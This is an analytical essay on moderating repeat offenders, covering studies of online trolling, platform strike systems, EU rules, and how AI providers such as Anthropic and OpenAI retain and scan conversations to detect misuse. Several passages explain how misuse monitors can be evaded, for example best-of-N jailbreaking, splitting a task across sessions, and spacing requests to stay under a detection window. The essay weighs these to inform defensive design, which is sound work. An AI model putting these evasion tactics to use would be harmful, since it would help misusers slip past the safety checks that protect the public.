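Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015), in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, studied nearly 40 million comments posted by 1.7 million users over 18 months on CNN, the political site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN. They compared users whom moderators later banned permanently with users who posted about as often and were never banned.

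A classifier used a user's first ten posts to predict whether the user belonged to the banned or unbanned group, with an average AUC of 0.82. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen banned user a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unbanned one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.80 with only five posts.

The text of the posts helped least. On CNN, it gave an AUC of 0.62 alone, while the moderators' earlier deletions gave 0.75. Since the same moderators delete posts and ban users, the classifier may partly have learned whom they disliked. That can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier still reached an AUC of 0.79 across the three sites without deletion data.

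The banned users fell into two groups of roughly equal size. Some had most of their posts deleted from the start, and the classifier caught 99% of them. The others had few posts deleted, much like users who were never banned, until the second half of their time on the site. The classifier caught only 41% of these late offenders, the closest match in this research to an honest user who becomes harmful. A version trained only to find late offenders caught 83%, so their early posts contained some warning signs. However, Cheng and colleagues don't report how many innocent users that version flagged.

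Independent raters scored the banned users' posts at 3.0 out of 5 for appropriateness early on and 2.3 near the end, so these users did get worse. But moderators were also more likely to delete a late post than an early one of similar quality. A growing number of deletions therefore exaggerates how much a user has changed, and some users were banned even though their deletion rate was falling.

In a test where half the users were later banned, about one in five of the users the classifier flagged were never banned. The published scores imply a recall of about 64% and a false positive rate of about 16%. On CNN, where moderators banned 3.3% of users, a classifier with those rates would be right about only 12% of the people it flagged. The true figure might be somewhat better, since banned users are easier to tell from the general population than from the equally active users in the test, but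 the classifier would still be a poor basis for banning anyone after ten posts.

### Ordinary people on a bad day

*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested whether circumstances could make people behave badly. The researchers recruited 667 people online and gave each of them either an easy quiz or a very hard one. The hard quiz put people in a worse mood. Everyone then had to comment on an article about the 2016 American primaries. Some participants saw insulting or provocative comments in the first three places under the article, while others saw civil ones. Two experts who didn't know which group a comment came from judged whether it was trolling.

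| First three comments | After an easy quiz | After a hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 35% trolling | 49% trolling |
| Trolling | 47% trolling | 68% trolling |

The increase from 35% to 68% is more informative than either figure alone, because the definition of trolling included sarcasm and irrelevant remarks, and the participants were paid strangers who had to comment on a divisive subject.

The researchers then looked for the same effects in 16.5 million comments on CNN. People with no earlier flagged posts in other discussions wrote 26% of the posts that readers flagged as abusive. When none of the first four posts in an exchange were flagged, a fifth post by a newcomer had a 2% chance of being flagged. The chance was 7% when one of the four was flagged and 49% when all four were. Inflammatory articles explain part of this, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared exchanges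 under the same article.

Bad behaviour also carried over to new discussions. After a user's first flagged post, their next post in a different discussion was flagged 4.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for similar users with no flags. The risk was highest within five minutes of the flagged post and fell the longer users waited before posting again.

Finally, the researchers compared how well different kinds of information predicted whether a particular post would get a flag.

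| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| The posts just before it in the discussion | 0.74 |
| The user's whole record of flagged posts | 0.66 |
| The user's latest post elsewhere and the time since | 0.60 |
| The preceding posts and the user's latest post elsewhere | 0.77 |
| Everything, including the topic and time of day | 0.78 |

The situation was a better predictor than the user's record. Once the classifier had the preceding posts and the user's latest post, the rest of the user's history barely improved its predictions.

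### Why both findings can hold

One study predicted whether moderators would ever ban a user, and the other predicted whether a user's next post would be abusive. A ban depends on what someone does over dozens or hundreds of posts, which gives differences between people time to show, while a single post depends much more on the circumstances at the time. The 2017 study also removed banned users from the CNN data before looking for these effects, because it was about ordinary people. That left fewer habitual offenders who could be identified from their records.

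Suppose a site has 900 ordinary users who break the rules in 2% of their posts and 100 habitual offenders who do so in 10%. If each user writes 100 posts, the ordinary users commit 1,800 violations and the habitual offenders 1,000. Most violations come from ordinary users, even though a habitual offender's post is five times as likely to break the rules.

If the site penalised people after one violation, it would penalise all 100 habitual offenders and about 780 of the ordinary users. If it waited until the seventh violation, it would penalise about 88 habitual offenders and only 4 ordinary users. But each habitual offender could then commit six violations before being penalised, which is tolerable for rude comments but not for working exploits.

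The example assumes that violations are independent. But someone having a bad evening may commit five in an hour, and a simple count would make them look like a habitual offender. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the late offenders in the earlier study may have included such people, drawn into a heated argument shortly before the ban, and that those who offended from the start were more likely to be trolls by disposition. That fits the difference between 99% and 41%, although nobody tested the late offenders' motives.

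### How platforms count strikes

Most large platforms apply this reasoning through a strike system, in which each recorded violation counts towards a penalty until it expires. The table combines YouTube's current rules with those in Meta's *Restricting accounts* and *Counting strikes*.

| | YouTube | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | Usually a warning | Usually a warning, recorded as the first strike |
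| Early penalties | First strike: no uploads for a week | Strikes 2 to 6: limits on features such as posting in groups |
| Later penalties | Second strike within 90 days: no posting for two weeks | Strike 7: no posting for a day, rising to 30 days from strike 10 |
| Loss of the account | Possible at three strikes within 90 days | Possible after repeated warnings and restrictions |
| Expiry of a strike | 90 days | One year |

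Both companies can remove an account after a single very serious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. Meta also considers a violation's severity and context when deciding whether to give a strike. It usually gives no strike for content that is more than 90 days old when Meta finds it, or more than four years old for severe violations. If it removes several posts at once without a separate notice for each, it may count them as one strike. This partly addresses the case of a user who commits several violations in one evening, with no warning between posts.

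A fixed expiry date also lets a careful offender space out violations to stay below the limit. A YouTube channel that earned a strike every 46 days would never have more than two at a time, despite about eight violations a year. On Facebook, a user with six evenly spaced strikes a year would never reach the seventh. YouTube reserves the right to close accounts for repeated violations even when their strikes stay below the limit, so it can act against someone who is obviously timing their violations.

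The companies say that most people who receive a first penalty don't receive a second. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, which announced its 2019 reform, reported that 94% of users with one strike never got another. YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reported that more than 80% of warned creators never broke the rules again. These figures are the closest that platforms publish to a measure of role persistence, but they count only the violations YouTube detected, and some of the creators may have stopped uploading.

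### Meta's lighter penalties

Until 2023 Facebook quickly imposed long penalties, such as a 30-day ban on posting. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, had complained that the penalty system was opaque and could be disproportionate. In February 2023 Meta announced that it would normally explain its rules to people first and block them from posting only from the seventh violation. The Oversight Board (2023) welcomed this as a direct response to its concerns.

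Bickert (2023) gave Meta's reasons in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*. Nearly 80% of users with few strikes didn't break the rules again within 60 days. Some had done nothing wrong, such as a person who jokes about going to "kidnap" a friend for dinner. The long blocks had also made it harder to spot patterns, and sometimes allowed bad actors to stay on the site longer. This makes sense because someone who can't post can't add to the evidence against them.

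The 80% figure is weaker support for warnings than it looks. A user who breaks the rules in 2% of posts and writes 11 posts in 60 days has an 80% chance of no violations in that time, even without a warning. To show that the warning helped, Meta would need to compare warned users with similar users who weren't warned.

Meta has since let users erase a first strike by taking a short course, unless the violation was severe. It introduced the option on Facebook in August 2024 and extended it to its other platforms in December, according to The Washington Times (2024). More than 2.1 million Facebook users and 290,000 Instagram users completed the course in three months of early 2025, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*.

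Almost half of the Facebook users who answered a survey afterwards said they hadn't known the rule, and more than a third said Meta had misunderstood their post. Users have an obvious reason to give either answer, because both excuse them. But if Meta did misunderstand many of those posts, the course leaves its mistakes undiscovered. Users can either appeal or take the course to remove the warning, and those who take the course get rid of the strike without anyone finding out whether Meta was wrong. Meta gives no figure for how many people broke the rules again after the course, so its effect on later behaviour is unknown.

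### Whether removing a post changes what comes next

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) provides better evidence, from 412 million Facebook comments posted in the summer of 2022. The study uses the way Facebook enforces its rule against threats and incitement. A classifier scores each comment. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from readers who use the default settings, and above a higher one it deletes the comment and warns the commenter.

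Comments that score just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so which ones Facebook deletes is largely down to chance. If users whose comments were deleted then behave differently from users whose comments stayed up, the deletion is probably the cause. This method is called regression discontinuity. The version in this study also allows for deletions prompted by something other than the score, such as a complaint from another user.

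Among people without a recent violation, those just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion with a warning reduced that by about half (0.12). It also reduced the number of comments people wrote in the first week from about 13 to 8. After four weeks, the drop in commenting was small enough to be chance, but the drop in violations remained, which suggests that people came back and behaved better.

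People with one recent violation had a comment deleted and were also suspended from posting for a day. Over four weeks they had 0.28 fewer comments hidden or deleted (plausible range 0.07 to 0.48). Because the suspension always came with a deletion, the study can't show how much the suspension added. Hiding a comment without telling the author had no measurable effect on the author's later conduct.

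In threads with up to 20 comments, deletion also led to about 0.9 fewer later interventions against other participants, which fits the finding that trolling spreads. In longer threads, it had no clear effect on them.

These results apply only to borderline comments, because the comparison doesn't work for other kinds. They also depend on what Facebook's systems could detect, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the systems missed would look the same in the data as one who stopped making them.

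The 2015 study by Cheng and colleagues seems to show the opposite. It matched users whose first five posts were of similar quality, then compared those who had at least four deleted with those who had at most one. The users who lost more posts wrote worse ones afterwards, which suggests that unfair punishment can backfire. However, the matching relied on a fairly weak classifier, so the deleted posts may have been worse in ways it missed. The Facebook result is stronger evidence because chance played a larger part in whose posts were deleted. Both results could still be true, since having one post deleted with an explanation is very different from losing nearly everything you write.

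### One severe threat and a long record

The Oversight Board's first decision about a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. His account had collected numerous strikes in a year, nearly enough for automatic removal. Meta banned him because of the threats, and only after the journalist had complained twice to people she knew at the company.

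The Board agreed with the ban. It described two mostly parallel enforcement tracks, one for a single extreme violation and one for accumulated strikes, and criticised the lack of anything in between. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, and his threats were in ordinary posts. The Board suggested that temporarily making an account read-only would be more likely to change such a user's behaviour. An AI provider can make the same mistake, for example by removing access to advanced hacking tools from a user who has been writing phishing emails.

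After the ban, the man kept posting on other companies' platforms, to a much smaller audience. Meta had also disabled other accounts linked to him, two of which had targeted the journalist. Losing 70,000 followers matters to someone who wants attention, even if he can open a new account in five minutes. A criminal who wants a working exploit has no followers to lose, so he gives up much less by moving to another AI provider. One case can't show how often banned users move or whether they get worse when they do, and the Facebook study measured only what people did on Facebook.

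### The European rule on repeat offenders

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes a version of the strike system compulsory. Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to warn users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content" and then suspend them for a reasonable period. Platforms must also warn people who frequently file plainly unfounded complaints, and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period.

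Platforms must also judge each case individually, as the text in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms* sets out. The factors they have to consider include:

- how many illegal items or unfounded complaints the user submitted in a given period
- what proportion they made up of everything the user submitted
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the user intended, where the platform can tell

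The first two factors can favour different people. Someone with 10 illegal posts out of 10,000 has twice as many as someone with 5 out of 10, but a far smaller proportion. A plain count of strikes treats the first person as worse. Considering the proportion protects heavy users whose rare mistakes add up, but it also helps people who alternate between honest and harmful work. The judgement then has to depend mostly on how serious the harmful part is.

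Article 23 applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store what users provide and spread it to the public at their request. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit this definition. Small companies are mostly exempt. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules, but it classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function. The law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the deadline to meet the extra obligations.

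So Article 23 probably doesn't govern how OpenAI treats someone who misuses ChatGPT in private. It might apply to a feature that lets users publish material to everyone, if that feature counts as a platform in its own right. Even then, the duty to suspend would depend on "manifestly illegal" content, and a request to check whether some login details still work isn't clearly legal or illegal.

### Strikes without a proven violation

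Strikes depend on someone establishing that a violation occurred. Moderators get this wrong, as the joke about kidnapping shows, but a second moderator can read the same post, ask what the friends had planned and correct the mistake. With the login request, a second reviewer would be as uncertain as the first, because neither would know whether the server's owner had agreed. Reviewers will never find out whether many such requests were violations or false alarms.

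If an AI provider counted each suspicious session as a strike, a user's total would mostly reflect how often they do sensitive work. Suppose the provider adopted YouTube's limit of three strikes in 90 days, and each of an honest penetration tester's sessions had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged. A tester with 100 sessions in that time would have an 88% chance of reaching the limit. Letting strikes expire wouldn't help, because the tester would get new ones as fast as the old ones expired.

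Strikes suit AI misuse better when the violation is visible in the session or the account records, as when a user asks for help hacking a named ex-partner's phone or resells access against the provider's rules. In such cases, a warning may also teach users the rules. Someone who didn't know that resale was forbidden can stop, as many Facebook users apparently did after a deletion. But a criminal who gets a warning about stolen passwords already knew that stealing them was wrong, and mainly learns which wording triggered the monitor.

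The research on mood probably applies to only part of the problem. Someone furious with an ex-partner at midnight may have calmed down by morning, so a delay could prevent harm without any judgment about the person's character. The ransomware attacks by Goldberg and his co-conspirators took planning and went on for months, so a cooling-off period would hardly have interrupted them. Debt and recruitment by an acquaintance are also situational, but they last longer than a bad mood and leave little trace in a conversation with an AI system.

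The strongest predictor in the CNN data, the posts above a comment, has no close equivalent for AI providers either. Commenters could copy bad behaviour they saw in those posts, and the site could see the same posts. Most AI users work alone, so a provider usually has to rely on the current conversation and the user's record. On CNN's site, the record was the weaker predictor of a single act, even though moderators could read every offence.

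## What does keeping a history cost in privacy?

A provider can compare a user's sessions only if it keeps some record of them. Unlike comments on a news site, conversations with an AI system are private, and they often contain other people's secrets as well as the user's. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed about how much to keep, mainly for business customers who were used to providers keeping nothing.

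### Thirty days of logs

Many of these customers had zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after processing them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped allowing this for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period for prompts and responses, including when customers used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The rule didn't affect other models.

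Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits small rewordings of the same prompt, often hundreds, until the model complies.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the logs. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

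Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally understood the security argument, but many in regulated industries found it difficult to use models on these terms. They had to notify all their customers and update contracts when adding another company that holds sensitive data. Some also had to follow strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

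On August 19 OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as software that compares a customer's related conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Aleah Houze, the company's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in a later one. Together, the questions might reveal an attack, but an honest penetration tester could easily ask both in the same week. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers.

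Less than two weeks later, on September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had designed with more than 100 customers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic therefore temporarily gave up logs that it had called essential weeks earlier. It may have thought these customers were unlikely to cause serious harm in the meantime, or it may have feared losing them.

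OpenAI began rolling out its system on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November.

### Where the conversations go

By then the two companies had arrived at similar designs, in which the customer can store the conversations while the provider's software scans for misuse.

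| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage, if the customer opts in |
| Encryption keys | Eligible customers can add their own | Customers can add their own, and OpenAI's key alone then can't decrypt the records | Customers can use their own |
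| What reads the content | Software, then approved reviewers if it raises a flag | Software | Software, if the customer opts for fully automated review |
| Who investigates a flag | Anthropic | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| What the provider's staff can learn | The content of flagged conversations | The category and severity of the alert | No content, under fully automated review |
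| Main exceptions | Flagged data, and data the law requires Anthropic to keep, can stay longer than 30 days | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review | Each protection is optional |

OpenAI has also published a technical white paper and an implementation guide. According to Convective's summary of the guide, the system stores a conversation only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The system encrypts the conversation and writes it to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are.

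Storing only some conversations exposes less private information, but software can't compare conversations that weren't stored. Suppose the system keeps a random 20% of conversations that look harmless. If someone asks for the two halves of a port scanner in separate sessions, there is only a 4% chance that the system keeps both. Keeping every conversation from a random 20% of users would take about as much storage and raise that chance to 20%.

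In a second version of Private Safety Processing, OpenAI stores the encrypted content itself and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. It can move a customer to this version by giving written notice that a model is no longer eligible for zero data retention.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic analyses a "rolling window" of traffic but has not said how long the window is. The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer deletes the data after a week, the software would have only a week of history to compare.

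Sending flags to the customer works well when an employee of an honest firm misuses the firm's account, because the employer can check which client the employee was working for and whether the server's owner agreed. An AI provider usually can't. Sending flags to the customer works badly when the customer is the criminal. Even at an honest firm, the flag could reach the wrong person. Goldberg managed incident response, so his own team might have received the alert if he had used his employer's account for the attacks.

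OpenAI can still act against a criminal customer because it receives the alert's category and severity. But an alert for a severe credential attack could come from either an authorised test or a theft. Customers can appeal by sharing the conversation, so an honest firm may have to give up its privacy to clear itself, and a law firm may not be allowed to share it. For severe risks, OpenAI can use a fallback called Safety Retention to keep and review a particular customer's flagged content. It has to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest customers but gives a criminal time to leave.

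Both designs also give customers more work, since they have to investigate the alerts. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A large bank already has people who can investigate alerts, but a five-person security firm may not.

### When software can read what staff can't

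OpenAI promises that its personnel can't read the content, but as Convective points out, that promise covers people and not systems. A language model has to process a prompt to answer it, and so does a safety classifier to classify it. Many of Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. So even if the customer holds the key to the stored copy, the provider's software needs the unencrypted text during processing.

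Whoever controls the software controls what it looks for and reports. An employee who isn't allowed to open conversations might still be able to change the program that reads them. A program that returns only "cyber, high severity" today could, after an update, return a summary of the conversation or look for whistleblowers as well as malware.

Confidential computing could reduce how much customers have to trust the provider. It uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so that even the people who run the machine can't normally read it. Remote attestation then lets the customer check which program is running:

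1. An auditor inspects the monitoring program and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. When the program starts, the processor calculates the hash and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
3. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the hash with the auditor's.
4. If they match, the customer's system releases the key to the stored conversations.

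In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such techniques offer stronger guarantees than a policy alone. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Each update changes the software's hash, so a provider that revises its classifiers whenever somebody finds a new jailbreak would need frequent approvals from customers. Customers who approve every update automatically would gain little from the check.

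Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether its judgments are accurate. The hardware's protections can also fail. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from these processors using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the company running it has but outside hackers rarely do.

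### What consumers get

These protections are for businesses. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't cover the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic's June rule didn't affect its consumer plans, because the company already kept those conversations. A freelance tester with a personal subscription therefore leaves a longer record than a bank employee who asks the same question.

For business customers without special terms, OpenAI normally keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

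The table shows the main retention periods in the companies' consumer policies as of late 2025.

| Service | Ordinary chats | Deleted or unsaved chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Usually up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it, with no fixed limit |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, with copies for training kept for up to 5 years if the user allows it | Usually up to 30 days | Flagged content for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 |
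| Gemini | 18 months by default, which users can change | 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen, separated from the account |

A provider that keeps chats until the user deletes them may have years of evidence about an account. This makes it easier to find a change in the user's behavior between March and June, but it also means that much more private information could be exposed. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive accounts people ever have.

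### What can happen to a log

The damage from a breach grows with the retention period. If traffic is steady, someone who steals a two-year archive gets about 24 times as many conversations as someone who steals a 30-day one. These thefts don't always require skill. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to the internet.

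Logs of security work are particularly valuable to criminals. A request to check whether login details still work may contain those details, and the logs from a month of legitimate penetration testing may list clients' unrepaired flaws. Keeping each customer's logs in that customer's own cloud storage avoids creating one large target, but then every customer has to protect its own logs.

Courts can also order a company to keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to keep new conversations lasted until late September and covered millions of consumers with no connection to the case, but not API customers with zero data retention. In November the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Under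 the new business systems, a bank may have up to 30 days of its conversations in its own storage, and someone suing the bank could ask for them.

A company may also find new uses for data it has kept. Anthropic says that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will, but it has changed its policy for consumers. In 2025 it began asking them to let it train on new and resumed chats, which it had not previously done by default. The change didn't apply to old chats that users didn't resume, but it shows that a service's terms may change after someone starts using it.

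### Do people hold back?

Keeping a history can do harm even if nobody steals or misuses it, because people may avoid asking about things they are entitled to know. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency monitored the internet.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) compared trends in views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after the surveillance revelations of June 2013. The data ran from January 2012 to August 2014. Excluding the article on Hamas, whose traffic was unusual, monthly views had been rising, then fell by nearly 30% immediately after the revelations and continued to decline. Penney found no comparable drop for groups of less sensitive articles.

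Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches instead. An early version of the paper used 282 search terms in 11 countries. People had rated each term for how likely it was to embarrass someone or get them into trouble with the US government. After the revelations, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 percentage points compared with other terms. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms, such as those about health, also fell.

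The two estimates differ greatly, perhaps because the Wikipedia articles were all about terrorism. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the revelations. But two different methods found a decline at the same time, so some people probably did hold back. Neither study can show how many of them had honest reasons to read or search, although nearly all of them probably did.

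It is less clear how far these results apply to AI systems. The revelations were sudden, dominated the news and concerned a government, while a retention period is a line in a policy that few people read. But people also tell chatbots things they would never type into a search engine. There appears to be no similar before-and-after study of chatbot users. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game"*, interviewed 19 users and found that some left out or falsified sensitive details, or asked only for general advice, while others accepted the risk to get a more useful answer. This confirms that some users censor themselves, but 19 interviews can't show how common that is or whether shorter retention would reduce it.

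Even a modest effect could matter because honest sessions far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and 5% of all sessions concern subjects people are nervous about. If people avoid a tenth of those because they know the provider keeps a history, about 5,000 honest sessions never happen. If the history also lets the provider stop 50 harmful sessions, about 100 honest sessions are lost for each harmful one stopped. That is worth it to prevent ransomware attacks but not to prevent spam.

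### Deleting sooner

The simplest way to keep less data is to delete conversations sooner. A 30-day window would cover some of the cases Anthropic has reported, such as the attacker who used one stolen key for about three weeks, but it is too short to compare a tester's work in June with their work in March. A short window also makes building a clean record less useful to a criminal, since most of that record will be gone by the time the misuse begins.

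An attacker who knows the length of the window can spread the work out. Suppose an attack requires four capabilities, and a detector like Magnet flags anyone who has gathered three. If the attacker obtains one every 16 days, a 30-day window never contains more than two, and the attacker has all four after 48 days. With a 60-day window, the detector would flag this attacker at the third capability, but that would also require keeping twice as much history on everyone else.

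Short retention windows also limit appeals. If a provider suspends a user on day 29 and the user appeals a week later, the earliest evidence may already be gone. The provider can avoid this by keeping the relevant conversations until the appeal is over and then deleting them.

### Keeping scores without content

A provider could delete a user's conversations and keep only a running score. CUSUM, which adds up evidence from successive sessions, needs nothing else from past sessions. If a change takes 18 sessions to detect and the user has 15 sessions a month, a system that relied on 30 days of records would always be three sessions short. A saved score would preserve the evidence from earlier sessions after their records were deleted.

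However, nobody can check a score once the conversations behind it are deleted. Suppose a tester's score rose because the software repeatedly treated a client's servers as unfamiliar. A reviewer could correct the mistake after seeing the client's name in the conversations, but not from the score alone. The provider also can't run an improved detector on text it has deleted. Anthropic's consumer policy allows it to keep a safety score for five years after deleting the flagged conversation, and during that time a user would struggle to prove that the score was wrong.

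A record of specific findings is easier to challenge. Magnet's list of capabilities, for example, could include the date of each mark and the few lines of output that justified it. That would reveal much less than the whole conversation, but if the output is a working exploit, those lines may also be the most dangerous part to store.

Users could also hold the evidence themselves. The provider would give the user the full text of each conversation and keep a hash of it. A user who appealed could submit the conversation, and the provider would check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. This would let honest users defend themselves without a large central archive, but it would do little to help investigators, because a criminal could delete the text.

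### Looking at groups instead of individuals

Another approach is to look for patterns across many users without letting analysts read individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system for this in *Clio*. It works in four main steps:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. The system groups similar summaries together.
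3. Claude writes a title and a description for each group.
4. The system discards groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

In a test on about 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In 2024 it also found real misuse by a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did. To act on the discovery, Anthropic had to trace the conversations back to the accounts, so this kind of analysis protects the privacy of people whose conversations fall in a suspicious group only until somebody investigates.

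Clio is useful for finding account farms and new kinds of misuse. It can also help a safety team correct classifiers that keep flagging a harmless kind of conversation, such as one about a role-playing game. But it is poorly suited to finding one person whose role has shifted. A tester who checks a victim's login details adds one summary to a large group about login checks. If the tester does something unusual enough to stand out, the resulting group may be too small for Clio to show.

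### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also bars companies from keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires.

Preventing misuse is a legitimate purpose, but the company still has to justify how much data it keeps. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic has argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing that detection requires 30 days. The best justification would be a test of how many attacks the software catches with 7, 30 and 90 days of history. If it caught hardly more with 30 days than with 7, the extra 23 days would be hard to justify. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

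A misuse score attached to an account is personal data under the regulation even if the provider has deleted every conversation, so the user can normally ask to see it and have errors corrected. Encrypted conversations also remain personal data while someone holds the key. The regulation doesn't cover truly anonymous statistics, but a system like Clio has to process personal conversations to produce them.

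The principle requires data to be "adequate", so a provider can also keep too little. If it intends to suspend people for suspected misuse, a score alone may not be enough to judge them accurately. A provider could satisfy both parts of the principle by deleting most unflagged conversations quickly and keeping the evidence behind a flag until the user has had a chance to challenge the flag.

A business customer usually decides why to process the data, and the provider processes it on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) listed abuse and safety monitoring as part of that service. Storing the conversations in the customer's cloud can make it easier to control who sees them, but it also gives the customer a searchable record of its employees' work. An employer that keeps this record to detect stolen credentials would need a separate justification for using it to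 find out who works slowly or is looking for another job.

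## What is owed to a user judged by past conduct?

Two penetration testers, both with the server owner's permission, ask an AI system to check whether some login details still work. The system helps the first tester but refuses the second, who found working passwords in an earlier session and never warned anyone about them. The second tester's client had asked to handle the warnings itself, but the AI provider doesn't know that.

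Someone could defend the second tester like this:

1. The two testers made the same request for the same kind of reason.
2. The provider treated them differently only because of earlier sessions.
3. Those sessions don't prove that the second tester is doing anything wrong now. They only support a prediction.
4. It is unfair to burden people because of a prediction about them.
5. So the refusal was unfair.

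The first premise is true, but the provider can't know that. In the earlier example, a history of unreported passwords raised the chance of harm from 1% to 17%, so from the provider's side the two requests carry different risks. The same figure also helps the second tester, since it means 83 of every 100 people with this history are honest.

The third premise doesn't hold for every record. If a user once asked for help hacking a named ex-partner's phone, the provider can restrict the account because of that request, without predicting what the user will do next. Records of dual-use work rarely show misuse that clearly.

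The fourth premise is too strong, because a bank that sends a passcode to confirm an odd payment is also acting on a prediction, and hardly anyone feels wronged by it. Punishing people on a prediction is harder to defend. In a 1977 example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. Any given spectator probably sneaked in, yet most people would object to making a randomly chosen one pay, because the same odds would apply to someone who had bought a ticket. A provider that banned a tester because testers as a group are risky would make the same mistake.

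A user's own record is better evidence than membership of a group, but it still concerns earlier sessions. It can justify delaying the user or asking for proof, and refusing if the possible harm is grave. A ban for misuse or a report to the police treats the user as a wrongdoer, so it should rest on evidence of something the user did. The threshold rule leaves out this distinction because it is based only on the size of each burden.

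### What equal treatment costs

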